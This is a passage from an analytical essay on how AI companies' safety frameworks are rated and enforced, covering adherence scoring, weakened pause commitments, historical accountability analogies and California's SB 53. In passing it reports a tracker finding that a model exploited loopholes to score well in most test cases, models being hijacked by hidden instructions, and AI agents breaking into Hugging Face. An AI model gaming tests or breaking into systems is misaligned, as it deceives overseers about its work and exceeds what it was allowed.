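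Most of the observed outcomes concern how models behave in benchmark tests, which doesn't show whether a company kept its promises. Reviewers came closest to testing this in the governance domain, where they compared companies' whistleblowing policies with how the companies had treated people who spoke up. They found mismatches at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta, for instance, had a policy that was reasonable on paper but had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. The four indicators on safety frameworks include no such comparison.

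### A detailed framework that its author ignores

An invented example shows how much this omission can matter. Suppose a rater lists ten equally valuable safety measures. Aspen, a large developer, promises eight in a polished framework but carries out only two. Birch promises three and carries them all out.

| | Aspen | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone (measures promised) | **80%** | 30% |
| Adherence (promises kept) | 25% | **100%** |
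| Average, with adherence worth 30% | **63.5%** | 51% |
| Average, with adherence worth 50% | 52.5% | **65%** |
| Measures promised and carried out | 20% | **30%** |

A rater who reads only the frameworks will rank Aspen far ahead, although Birch's customers get more protection. Including adherence in the score reverses the ranking only if adherence counts for more than 40% of the total.

Averaging also has a serious flaw because it can reward a company for promising little. A third developer that promised one easy measure and carried it out would score 10% for text and 100% for adherence. With equal weights, its average would be 55%, higher than Aspen's, though it would do less for safety than Aspen does. The last row of the table avoids this problem because it counts the measures carried out.

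The example doesn't show that thin frameworks are better. If Aspen kept four of its eight promises, it would deliver more than Birch despite breaking the other four. Customers might reasonably prefer Aspen's safeguards but trust Birch's statements.

### Whether companies write for the raters

Critics of document-based ratings can argue that scores depend on a framework's text, that text is easy to write, and that companies respond to scores. If so, ratings will encourage companies to fill their frameworks with promises they don't mean to keep. SaferAI's researchers themselves acknowledge that public assessment may encourage strong commitments made mainly for reputation.

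Scores depend on what companies write in their policies. An earlier review by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Amazon's safety policy 58%, taking off points partly because the policy did not mention model cards. A company that published model cards but did not mention them in its policy would have lost the same points. In SaferAI's study, xAI could earn credit for promising to share evaluation results even though it had released Grok 4 without a model card.

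A framework that scores well is not always easy to write. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, came third in SaferAI's study with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its 38% for governance was second only to Anthropic's. SaferAI discloses that it had helped to write G42's framework. Its advice may have been good, and G42 may follow the framework fully. But the result suggests that a company without a leading AI model can outscore those that have one if it gets help from people who know what a good framework should contain.

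If better wording is easy to adopt, though, the other companies should have copied it. SaferAI gave each company suggestions on every criterion, and anyone can read a rival's framework. Yet the median score was 18%, when a framework built from existing provisions would have scored 54%. Companies may fear being held to what they write, or may not care enough about the score to rewrite their frameworks.

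California penalizes AI companies for breaking their published frameworks, but the document a rater scores may not be the one the law enforces. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy instead of its legal compliance framework because the voluntary document was more comprehensive. A company can therefore put its most impressive promises in a voluntary document, where they improve its rating without adding much legal risk.

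Some evidence suggests that companies respond to ratings, at least when responding is easy. The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) advised Meta to complete the index's survey, which is itself one of the 37 indicators, and Meta had done so by the next edition. The institute also advised Anthropic to replace its loosely worded thresholds with numbers, and had to repeat the advice in July 2026. xAI stopped answering the survey.

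The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities use to score how much companies disclose about their models, offers a longer record. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports average scores of 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Companies may have learned after 2023 to disclose what the index counted, then scored poorly when the researchers added new indicators. But the 2025 edition also included companies it had not rated before, such as xAI, which scored 14, and their scores may explain some of the fall.

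None of these ratings shows a company editing its safety framework to satisfy a rubric. Even if Meta's framework had changed exactly as a rater recommended, new legal duties in California and Europe could explain the change just as well. Stronger evidence would be a revision that added wording from a rater's checklist while the company's tests and safeguards stayed the same.

### What happened to grades when pause commitments weakened

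A rating that tracked how much frameworks constrain companies should have fallen when companies weakened their promises to pause. Reviewers for the July 2026 Index judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if they approached specified danger levels. The report calls this a "moving goalpost", and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the criticism. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

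The grades for safety frameworks don't clearly reflect this criticism.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

Anthropic's framework received a better grade after the company dropped its unconditional pause commitment. The same rewrite introduced risk reports with some outside review, and the graders gave Anthropic credit for such measures. They may have thought the new duties were worth more than the lost promise. The better grade is also what critics of document-based ratings would expect if a company replaced a potentially burdensome promise with several pages of procedure.

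Changes to the panel could also explain the rise. Two of the eight reviewers from December had left by July, and one new reviewer had joined. Not every reviewer grades every domain. Suppose four people grade a framework and their average is 2.3, a C+. If one who gave it 1.7 leaves and a newcomer gives it 3.3, the average rises to 2.7, a B-, even if the framework hasn't changed. Since the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't check whether something like this happened.

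The other grades are no easier to interpret. OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025, before the institute collected evidence for either edition, so its unchanged framework grade doesn't show whether reviewers penalized the clause. Its overall grade fell from C+ to C, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. Google DeepMind's lower framework grade is consistent with a penalty for weakening its pause commitment, though reviewers also complained that it was unclear who at the company had authority to make decisions.

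SaferAI could run a better test, because it publishes its reasoning for each criterion and aims to keep its method fixed. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. Comparing the scores for versions 2.2 and 3 of Anthropic's policy on each criterion would show how many points the pause commitment had been worth and whether new procedures made up for their loss.

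### Why raters disagree

Investors have long faced conflicting ratings of companies' environmental and social records. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six rating agencies. The correlation between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They attributed 56% of the disagreement to agencies measuring the same topic differently. For example, one agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Another 38% came from agencies covering different topics, and only 6% from giving topics different weights. They also found signs that an agency's general opinion of a company influenced its scores on particular topics.

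Ratings of AI companies conflict too. SaferAI gave Meta's framework 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%. The same month, the Index gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its framework and Meta a D+. SaferAI's researchers say their rankings differ from the Index's overall rankings partly because the Index also considers things like research output. But that can't easily explain the difference in grades for frameworks alone, which the Index assessed under the same four headings as SaferAI.

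The two raters probably measured the same documents differently. SaferAI marked Google DeepMind down for discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Index's reviewers may have minded these less, or their respect for the company's research may have made them more generous about its framework. Such generosity would resemble the effect Berg and his co-authors found, but it can't be tested because the grades are confidential.

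Measuring models directly doesn't produce a single ranking either. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker by the startup Gray Swan, which ran models through 17 benchmarks. In 62.8% of cases, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes to score well instead of doing the task properly. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the hardest to hijack with hidden instructions. Which company looks safest depends on the model and the danger a buyer is considering.

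eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) tells business readers that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use, and that the Index works better as a "vendor-governance benchmark" than as a ranking of products. This is sensible advice. A hospital comparing suppliers could use the grades to decide which questions to ask, such as who can stop a release. It should also check the dates, because the evidence for the July edition ends before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

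Companies can also use ratings for safety-washing. If Larch's developer came first with a C+, it could truthfully advertise that independent experts had ranked it first for safety. Customers who never saw the grade might assume that the experts had found its products safe. One of the Index's reviewers similarly complained about companies presenting their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

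### The case for rating text

The best argument for rating companies on their documents is that nobody can judge whether a company kept a promise without knowing what it promised. A rater who rewards precise thresholds, such as xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty, therefore makes later breaches easier to detect, even if the rater never checks for them. Precise wording also makes it easier to notice when a company lowers its standards.

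Low scores can be more informative than high ones, which show only that a company has promised something. A low score shows that customers have no promise to rely on. Even if the company has excellent private practices, it could end them at any time without breaking its word.

Comparing texts also makes it harder for a developer to claim that a commitment, such as outside audits, is impractical when a competitor has already made it. The 54% figure is useful for this reason, because every provision behind it already appears in some company's framework.

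Mistral, a French developer that came last in the July Index, said the Index's framework was not suited to its approach to developing models, according to the AFP report in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. AFP explains that Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that Mistral had not answered the institute's survey despite many requests.

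The objection has some merit if it means that the Index penalises open models. One indicator measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. Mistral also can't monitor people who run its models on their own computers. But these are differences in risk as well as business model, so there is good reason to count them in a safety rating. Open models were also generally easier to manipulate in Gray Swan's tests, which did not depend on what the developers had written.

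Mistral received an F for its safety framework. It has not published one, although it promised to at the Seoul summit. Releasing open models doesn't explain the grade, because Meta has also released them and has a framework.

### What a rating of adherence would need

To rate adherence, a rater would first have to turn each framework into a numbered list of promises and record which ones fell due during the year. Suppose Larch's developer has made 30 promises, of which 12 fell due. It kept 9 and broke 2, and the evidence on the last is missing. Its adherence was then 75% if it broke the unverified promise and 83% if it kept it. The rater should leave the other 18 blank, because a company doesn't deserve credit for honouring a pause commitment that no model has triggered.

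The rater should also separate easy promises from hard ones. Suppose 8 of the 12 were easy to keep, such as publishing a report the developer had already written, and the other 4 meant delaying a product or losing a sale. If both breaches were among those 4, a single adherence score of about 80% would hide the fact that the developer kept only half of its hard promises.

Raters should take each promise from the version of the framework in force when work on the model began. Otherwise, a company could rewrite a rule on the day of a release and still get full marks. SaferAI's researchers note that Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded limits in xAI's draft framework, and that xAI left those limits out of the final version a month later. This was not a clear breach, because the framework was still a draft, but a rater who read only the final version would have had no reason to compare Grok 4 with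 the earlier limits.

Checking any of this requires access to test records, dates and internal decisions. Embedded evaluators such as METR's team at Anthropic could have that access, as could the outside assessors called for in the White House accord. But according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, the assessors are to report to a committee of the company's board. Customers would not learn the findings unless the company also let the assessors publish how many promises it had kept, broken or not yet had to keep.

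The assessors would need to be independent of the companies they rate. Reviewers for the Index criticised some developers for paying their outside testers, and in 2026 the institute began asking companies about evaluators' financial and governance ties. A fund that all the developers paid into could hire the assessors, so no company could punish an unfavourable finding by choosing different assessors the next year.

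The rater should publish the adherence score beside the text score instead of combining them. A hospital would then see that Aspen had promised 80% of the measures on the list but kept a quarter of those promises, and could ask which ones it had broken.

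## Whether promises made for reputation still create accountability

A hospital can ask Aspen, the invented developer with the polished framework, which promises it broke, because Aspen made some. This suggests a defence of frameworks that companies write mainly for show. Once the promise is public, the company may have to keep it, whatever its reason for making it. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

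1. A public promise sets a standard for what the company does.
2. Somebody other than the company's managers can see whether it meets the standard.
3. If it falls short, it loses something it values.
4. It can't avoid that loss by rewriting the promise.

If all four premises are true, the company has a reason to keep its word even if it cares nothing about safety. A reputational motive supports the third premise, since a company that published a framework to be admired must value admiration. But that motive also limits the argument, because such a company will keep the promise only while it values admiration more than avoiding the delay.

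### Governments and their old speeches

Political scientists have studied the same argument in disputes between governments. In *The Community Trap*, Schimmelfennig (2001) asked why the European Union opened membership talks with five formerly communist countries in 1998, although most of its members had reasons to delay. Of the twelve states that belonged before 1995, only Britain, Denmark and Germany had pressed for an early and firm commitment. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose farm and regional subsidies to poorer newcomers. The applicants had little to bargain with, since most of them did 40–65% of their trade with the Union, while the whole region accounted for at most about 5% of the Union members' external trade.

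But western European governments had said for decades that they were building a community open to all of Europe's liberal democracies, and the applicants could quote them. Schimmelfennig calls this shaming, or publicly exposing the difference between what someone declared and what they are doing now. It can work on a government that never believed its declaration, because the government still wants others to trust it. The shamers needn't be sincere either. Britain's Conservative governments apparently favoured enlargement because they hoped a larger Union would integrate less closely. The reluctant governments did not change their minds about their interests, but they stopped opposing enlargement openly.

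The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Schimmelfennig relied on public statements and acknowledged that he could not show directly that concern for credibility decided the outcome. The main sign that shaming has worked is that opponents fall silent, but governments also fall silent for other reasons.

Schimmelfennig's list of ways governments resist shaming fits the AI companies well. A government can reinterpret the standard, deny that it applies to the case, or appeal to a competing value. OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. xAI said its limit on dishonesty did not cover a coding model. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace of development. Schimmelfennig expected such replies to be harder to sustain when the standard is clear and the speaker has to stay consistent, so critics have good reason to prefer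 standards stated in numbers to those stated in adjectives.

Unlike the reluctant governments, the companies can also escape their commitments by rewriting them. Anthropic's board can amend the company's policy and announce the change the same day, while no member state could rewrite the Union's founding treaties by itself.

### What happened after governments signed treaties

Human rights treaties show whether a promise works when the government that made it can't rewrite it afterwards. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, examined 153 states between 1976 and 1999. For each year, they counted how many of six main UN treaties a state had ratified, including those on torture and on civil and political rights. They also scored the state's conduct, mostly from the US State Department's annual reports, on a scale from 1 (terror reached the whole population)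 to 5 (political murder was extremely rare).

To measure a state's links to the outside world, they also counted the international nongovernmental organisations, not just human rights groups, to which its citizens belonged. Their model then estimated how treaties and these links were related to the state's conduct, allowing for its past record, wealth, trade, population and level of democracy.

States that had ratified more treaties treated their citizens slightly worse, while states with links to more organisations treated them better. In the model, links to about 230 more organisations offset one extra treaty, and the average state had links to 495. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for changes that affected all states in a given year, the treaty result was no longer statistically significant, but the result for links remained.

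Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that because human rights treaties had no means of enforcement, a repressive government could sign for the sake of its image and perhaps use its signature to deflect criticism. Yet as more governments signed, it became harder for any of them to dismiss human rights as a domestic matter, and activists could cite the treaties when they publicised abuses. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this a "paradox of empty promises". They could not tell whether ratification made some governments more repressive or merely failed to stop those already becoming so.

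*The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) later disputed even the modest negative result. It argues that the organisations monitoring human rights became more demanding over time, which hid real improvements. After correcting for this, it finds that states that ratified treaties respected rights more. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had checked whether ratification drew extra attention by comparing reports on a small random sample of states before and after they ratified the torture convention. They found no general increase in what the reports said about torture, but their check was not designed to detect a standard that was rising for all states. Their result for outside links is based on the same kind of reports, so it might need correcting too. States with many links may also be more open in ways the model did not measure.

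The two studies leave it uncertain whether signing helps, but neither suggests that an unenforceable promise is enough by itself. Anyone who judges AI companies over several years also has to allow for rising expectations, or a company could behave better and still appear to be getting worse.

### Banks that began to talk like their critics

Some researchers think a promise can change an organisation from the inside, even if it began as publicity. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, a paper on corporate social responsibility (CSR), Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue that a gap between a company's words and its actions isn't necessarily bad, because announcing an ideal can stimulate improvement even if the company never fully lives up to it. On this view, critics who treat every unmet aspiration as hypocrisy may discourage useful promises.

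The Equator Principles offer a test of this idea. They are voluntary rules for banks that finance large projects such as dams and mines. Ten banks launched them in June 2003 after campaigners attacked four large banks over their lending, and by May 2012 there were 77 members. One campaigner said that a bank needed only to issue a press release to join. Some members avoided the rules by giving a project a lower risk category or by relabelling the loan as ordinary corporate finance.

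*Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) studies banks that adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for managing environmental and social risks in project finance. It draws on 42 interviews and more than 750 documents published between 2003 and 2010. At first the banks mostly talked about how many institutions had joined and why joining made business sense, while campaigners called the principles a fig leaf and demanded proof that banks applied them. From about 2007 the banks talked more about the issues their critics had raised, such as training, public reporting and implementation. Haack and colleagues call this "moral entrapment", meaning that a bank that has claimed a value in public for years finds it awkward to deny that it should act on it.

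Much of the accountability may have come from the banks' own staff. Banks hired environmental specialists to apply the principles, and these specialists then had a reason to push for more and could use campaigners' demands to support their case. Several interviewees compared the principles to a Trojan horse. People at banks that had not joined said they feared the principles might "get out of control", which suggests that membership had some effect.

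However, the documents show a change in what banks said. Haack and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of change inside individual banks and can't tell whether criticism caused the new language. BankTrack, a network of campaign groups that monitors banks, commented on a draft of the principles' third version. It complained that members still financed tar sands, coal-fired power plants and Arctic drilling while claiming to follow the "gold standard" for managing environmental and social risk.

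Aspirations can also discourage the people who believe in them. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) argues that when managers keep repeating an ideal that contradicts what the company does, they create tension among staff, who eventually disengage. The argument is conceptual and offers no new data, but it fits the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect from competition. If specialists give up or leave, the company loses the people who might have pushed it to keep its promises.

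### Who has used AI companies' promises against them

Published frameworks have given critics something to cite. Before 2023, if a journalist called an AI company reckless, the company could reply that it took safety seriously. Since then, critics have been able to quote a company's framework and ask whether the company followed it. The table lists five cases in which someone relied on a promise, and what happened next.

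| Promise | Who relied on it | The company's response | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: no model that lies more than half the time on an honesty test | The Midas Project | Said the limit did not cover a coding model | A later model scored just inside the limit; the reason is unknown |
| OpenAI: safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity | The Midas Project and others | Said it had meant a narrower rule | None traced to the criticism |
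| Google: new evaluations after a major update | The Midas Project | Cited earlier evaluations, then mentioned further tests | None traced to the criticism |
| Anthropic: define level 4 before reaching level 3 | Obsolete | Called the old policy outdated | Did not restore the promise |
| Anthropic: safeguards for level 3 models | Its own staff | Built defences against jailbreaks | Yes, according to Karnofsky |

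In the first four cases, outsiders got an explanation, but there is no clear evidence that they changed the company's behavior. The last case is more encouraging because Karnofsky's account resembles that of the banks, where employees could cite a public commitment when they asked for money or time. He worked on the policy, though, so he isn't a neutral witness.

A company's explanation of how it interprets a promise is also useful, because it can limit what the company says later. Since the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI has been on record about which two abilities together require the disputed safeguards. If it later finds that a model has both, it can't use the same defence for omitting those safeguards. Critics should therefore record how companies interpret their promises as well as the promises themselves.

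The cases also show which premises are weak in practice. xAI committed to a specific number, so the standard was clear and outsiders could see the breach, but there is little sign that xAI lost much by it. Outsiders could see that Anthropic had not defined level 4, but by then the company had withdrawn the promise. OpenAI's wording was unclear enough for the company to dispute what the standard required.

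### How SB 53 makes a promise enforceable

California's SB 53 strengthens the third premise by adding a legal penalty to the loss of reputation. The law applies most strictly to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they set capability thresholds and decide whether their safeguards are good enough. If a company doesn't follow its framework, California's attorney general can sue, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

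Suppose Larch's developer states in its compliance framework that it will finish a set of biological tests before every release, and then releases Larch with two of the tests unfinished. The attorney general has to prove what the framework required on the day of release and what the developer did, but not that Larch is dangerous or that anybody was harmed. The law also helps the state prove what the developer did. A lawsuit can compel the developer to hand over internal records, and the law protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation. Those employees may be the only people who know the tests were unfinished.

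If a promise appears in the framework the law covers, the developer's motive for making it is irrelevant. A sentence added to impress customers is as binding as one the developer's scientists fought for.

Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, so enforcement still depends on officials choosing to act. The law also leaves the fourth premise weak. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can loosen a rule before a release instead of breaking it. A false statement about compliance is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but it also makes it easier for a company that wrote vague rules to defend itself.

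States can also use older laws against safety claims made outside a framework. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed suits under consumer protection laws accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety* (2026). The accusations are still unproven. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states also want to restrict OpenAI's work on self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

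### Whether penalties teach companies to promise less

Critics and courts can punish a company for breaking a promise. But if they punish only broken promises, companies may learn to make fewer, or to make them so vague that nobody can tell whether they were kept. Critics and courts would then have fewer clear promises to hold companies to.

In an invented example, a firm promise to hold back unsafe models would bring Larch's developer $50 million in extra business, while a vague goal on the same subject would bring $35 million. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that it will break the firm promise. If a breach would cost $60 million, the expected loss is $12 million, which is less than the extra $15 million the promise brings in, so the promise is still worth making. If a breach would cost $100 million, the expected loss rises to $20 million and the developer does better with the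 vague goal. A heavier penalty therefore gives the developer less reason to make the promise, even though it would give the developer more reason to keep it.

The example keeps the chance of a breach fixed at 20%, although a heavier penalty should also make a breach less likely. A developer certain to keep its promise would lose nothing under any penalty. Heavy penalties therefore mainly discourage developers from promising when they doubt they can comply, and customers can learn something from who still makes the promise. But a careful developer may have good reason for doubt when the promise is about models that nobody has built yet.

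By Williams and Freund's reasoning, Anthropic's move from commitments to goals in February 2026 seems to have left the company with less to lose by going ahead with a risky model.

The timing counts against blaming SB 53, because Karnofsky had started pushing for the change months before California passed the law in September 2025. The pause commitment was also in the voluntary policy, which the law does not enforce. Even without a threat of punishment, a company might withdraw a promise because it doubted it could keep it, and this was one of Anthropic's reasons. Fear of criticism may have contributed, but the available evidence can't show how much.

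The same rewrite also committed Anthropic to regular risk reports, some with outside review. A company can usually keep procedural promises like these on its own, whereas a promise to keep risk below a certain level may depend on unsolved science. Companies that fear punishment may therefore keep making promises but choose ones they know they can fulfill. Some of these promises are useful, since a report can reveal a danger, but a promise to publish reports does not commit a company to stop if they reveal one.

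Companies without a published framework provide another test of the counterargument. METR found no framework for eight of the Seoul signatories. These companies had broken a promise to publish one, but nobody could accuse them of ignoring a threshold or safeguard they had never described. As the counterargument predicts, all the disputes in the table above concern companies that had written down something specific, though some of the eight may also have attracted less attention because their models were less capable.

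Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all kept their frameworks, however, and the first two have added a second, which suggests that silence is not clearly the safest choice. Customers, governments and recruits apparently still expect a company to have a framework, and California law now requires one. The danger at these leading companies is less that they will drop their frameworks than that they will stop including promises that are hard to keep.

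### Making silence expensive

One reply is to treat a missing promise as a bad sign, as a suspicious public does in the disclosure model of greenwashing. In the Larch example, suppose customers learned to discount vague goals, so that a vague goal brought the developer only $10 million in business. The firm promise would then be worth $40 million more than the goal, and the developer would make it unless a breach cost over $200 million. Critics could therefore keep heavy penalties without deterring the promise.

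Hospitals could count a company's silence against it by sending every supplier the same questions and treating a blank answer as "no". Journalists reporting a broken promise could say which competitors had never made it. Raters already do something similar. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, for example, gave Mistral an F for not publishing a framework. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui give some reason to think this can work, since they expected activists to influence governments whether or not those governments had ratified the human rights treaties. Once most governments had publicly accepted a norm, those that had not signed could be criticized too.

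Haack and colleagues argue that strict entry rules might have confined the Equator Principles to a small group of banks, and that a period in which members talk better than they act may be worth tolerating. The same patience is reasonable for an AI company that has just published its first framework and openly says which parts it can't yet carry out, but not for one that has advertised a safeguard for three years without putting it in place. Tolerance without a deadline would also let companies benefit from the reputation indefinitely, which is what campaigners suspected the banks of doing.

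Those best placed to penalise silence often have little reason to do it. A hospital, for example, gains almost nothing from preventing a catastrophe elsewhere, so it may not send the list of questions, or may ignore the answers if Larch is cheap.

The other response is to set a minimum by law, so that no company can gain by promising less. SB 53 partly does this. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but lets them choose their own thresholds and, to a large extent, how strict their safeguards will be. A fuller law could list the dangers that every large developer must test for, require someone other than the chief executive to approve a release, and bar developers from loosening a safeguard while a model that needs it is awaiting release. It would also weaken the excuse that a careless rival will go ahead anyway, at least if the same law covers that rival.

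However, lawmakers could choose the wrong tests, as Anthropic did when it required testing every three months. They could also set the minimum too low, and companies might then treat it as all they have to do. To give companies a reason to keep making stricter voluntary promises, the law could punish a company fully for falling below the minimum or lying about its conduct, but reduce the penalty if it broke a stricter promise of its own and reported this promptly. Larch's developer could then promise an extra month of testing, and if it managed only three weeks, it would not risk the full fine as long as it told the public before the release.
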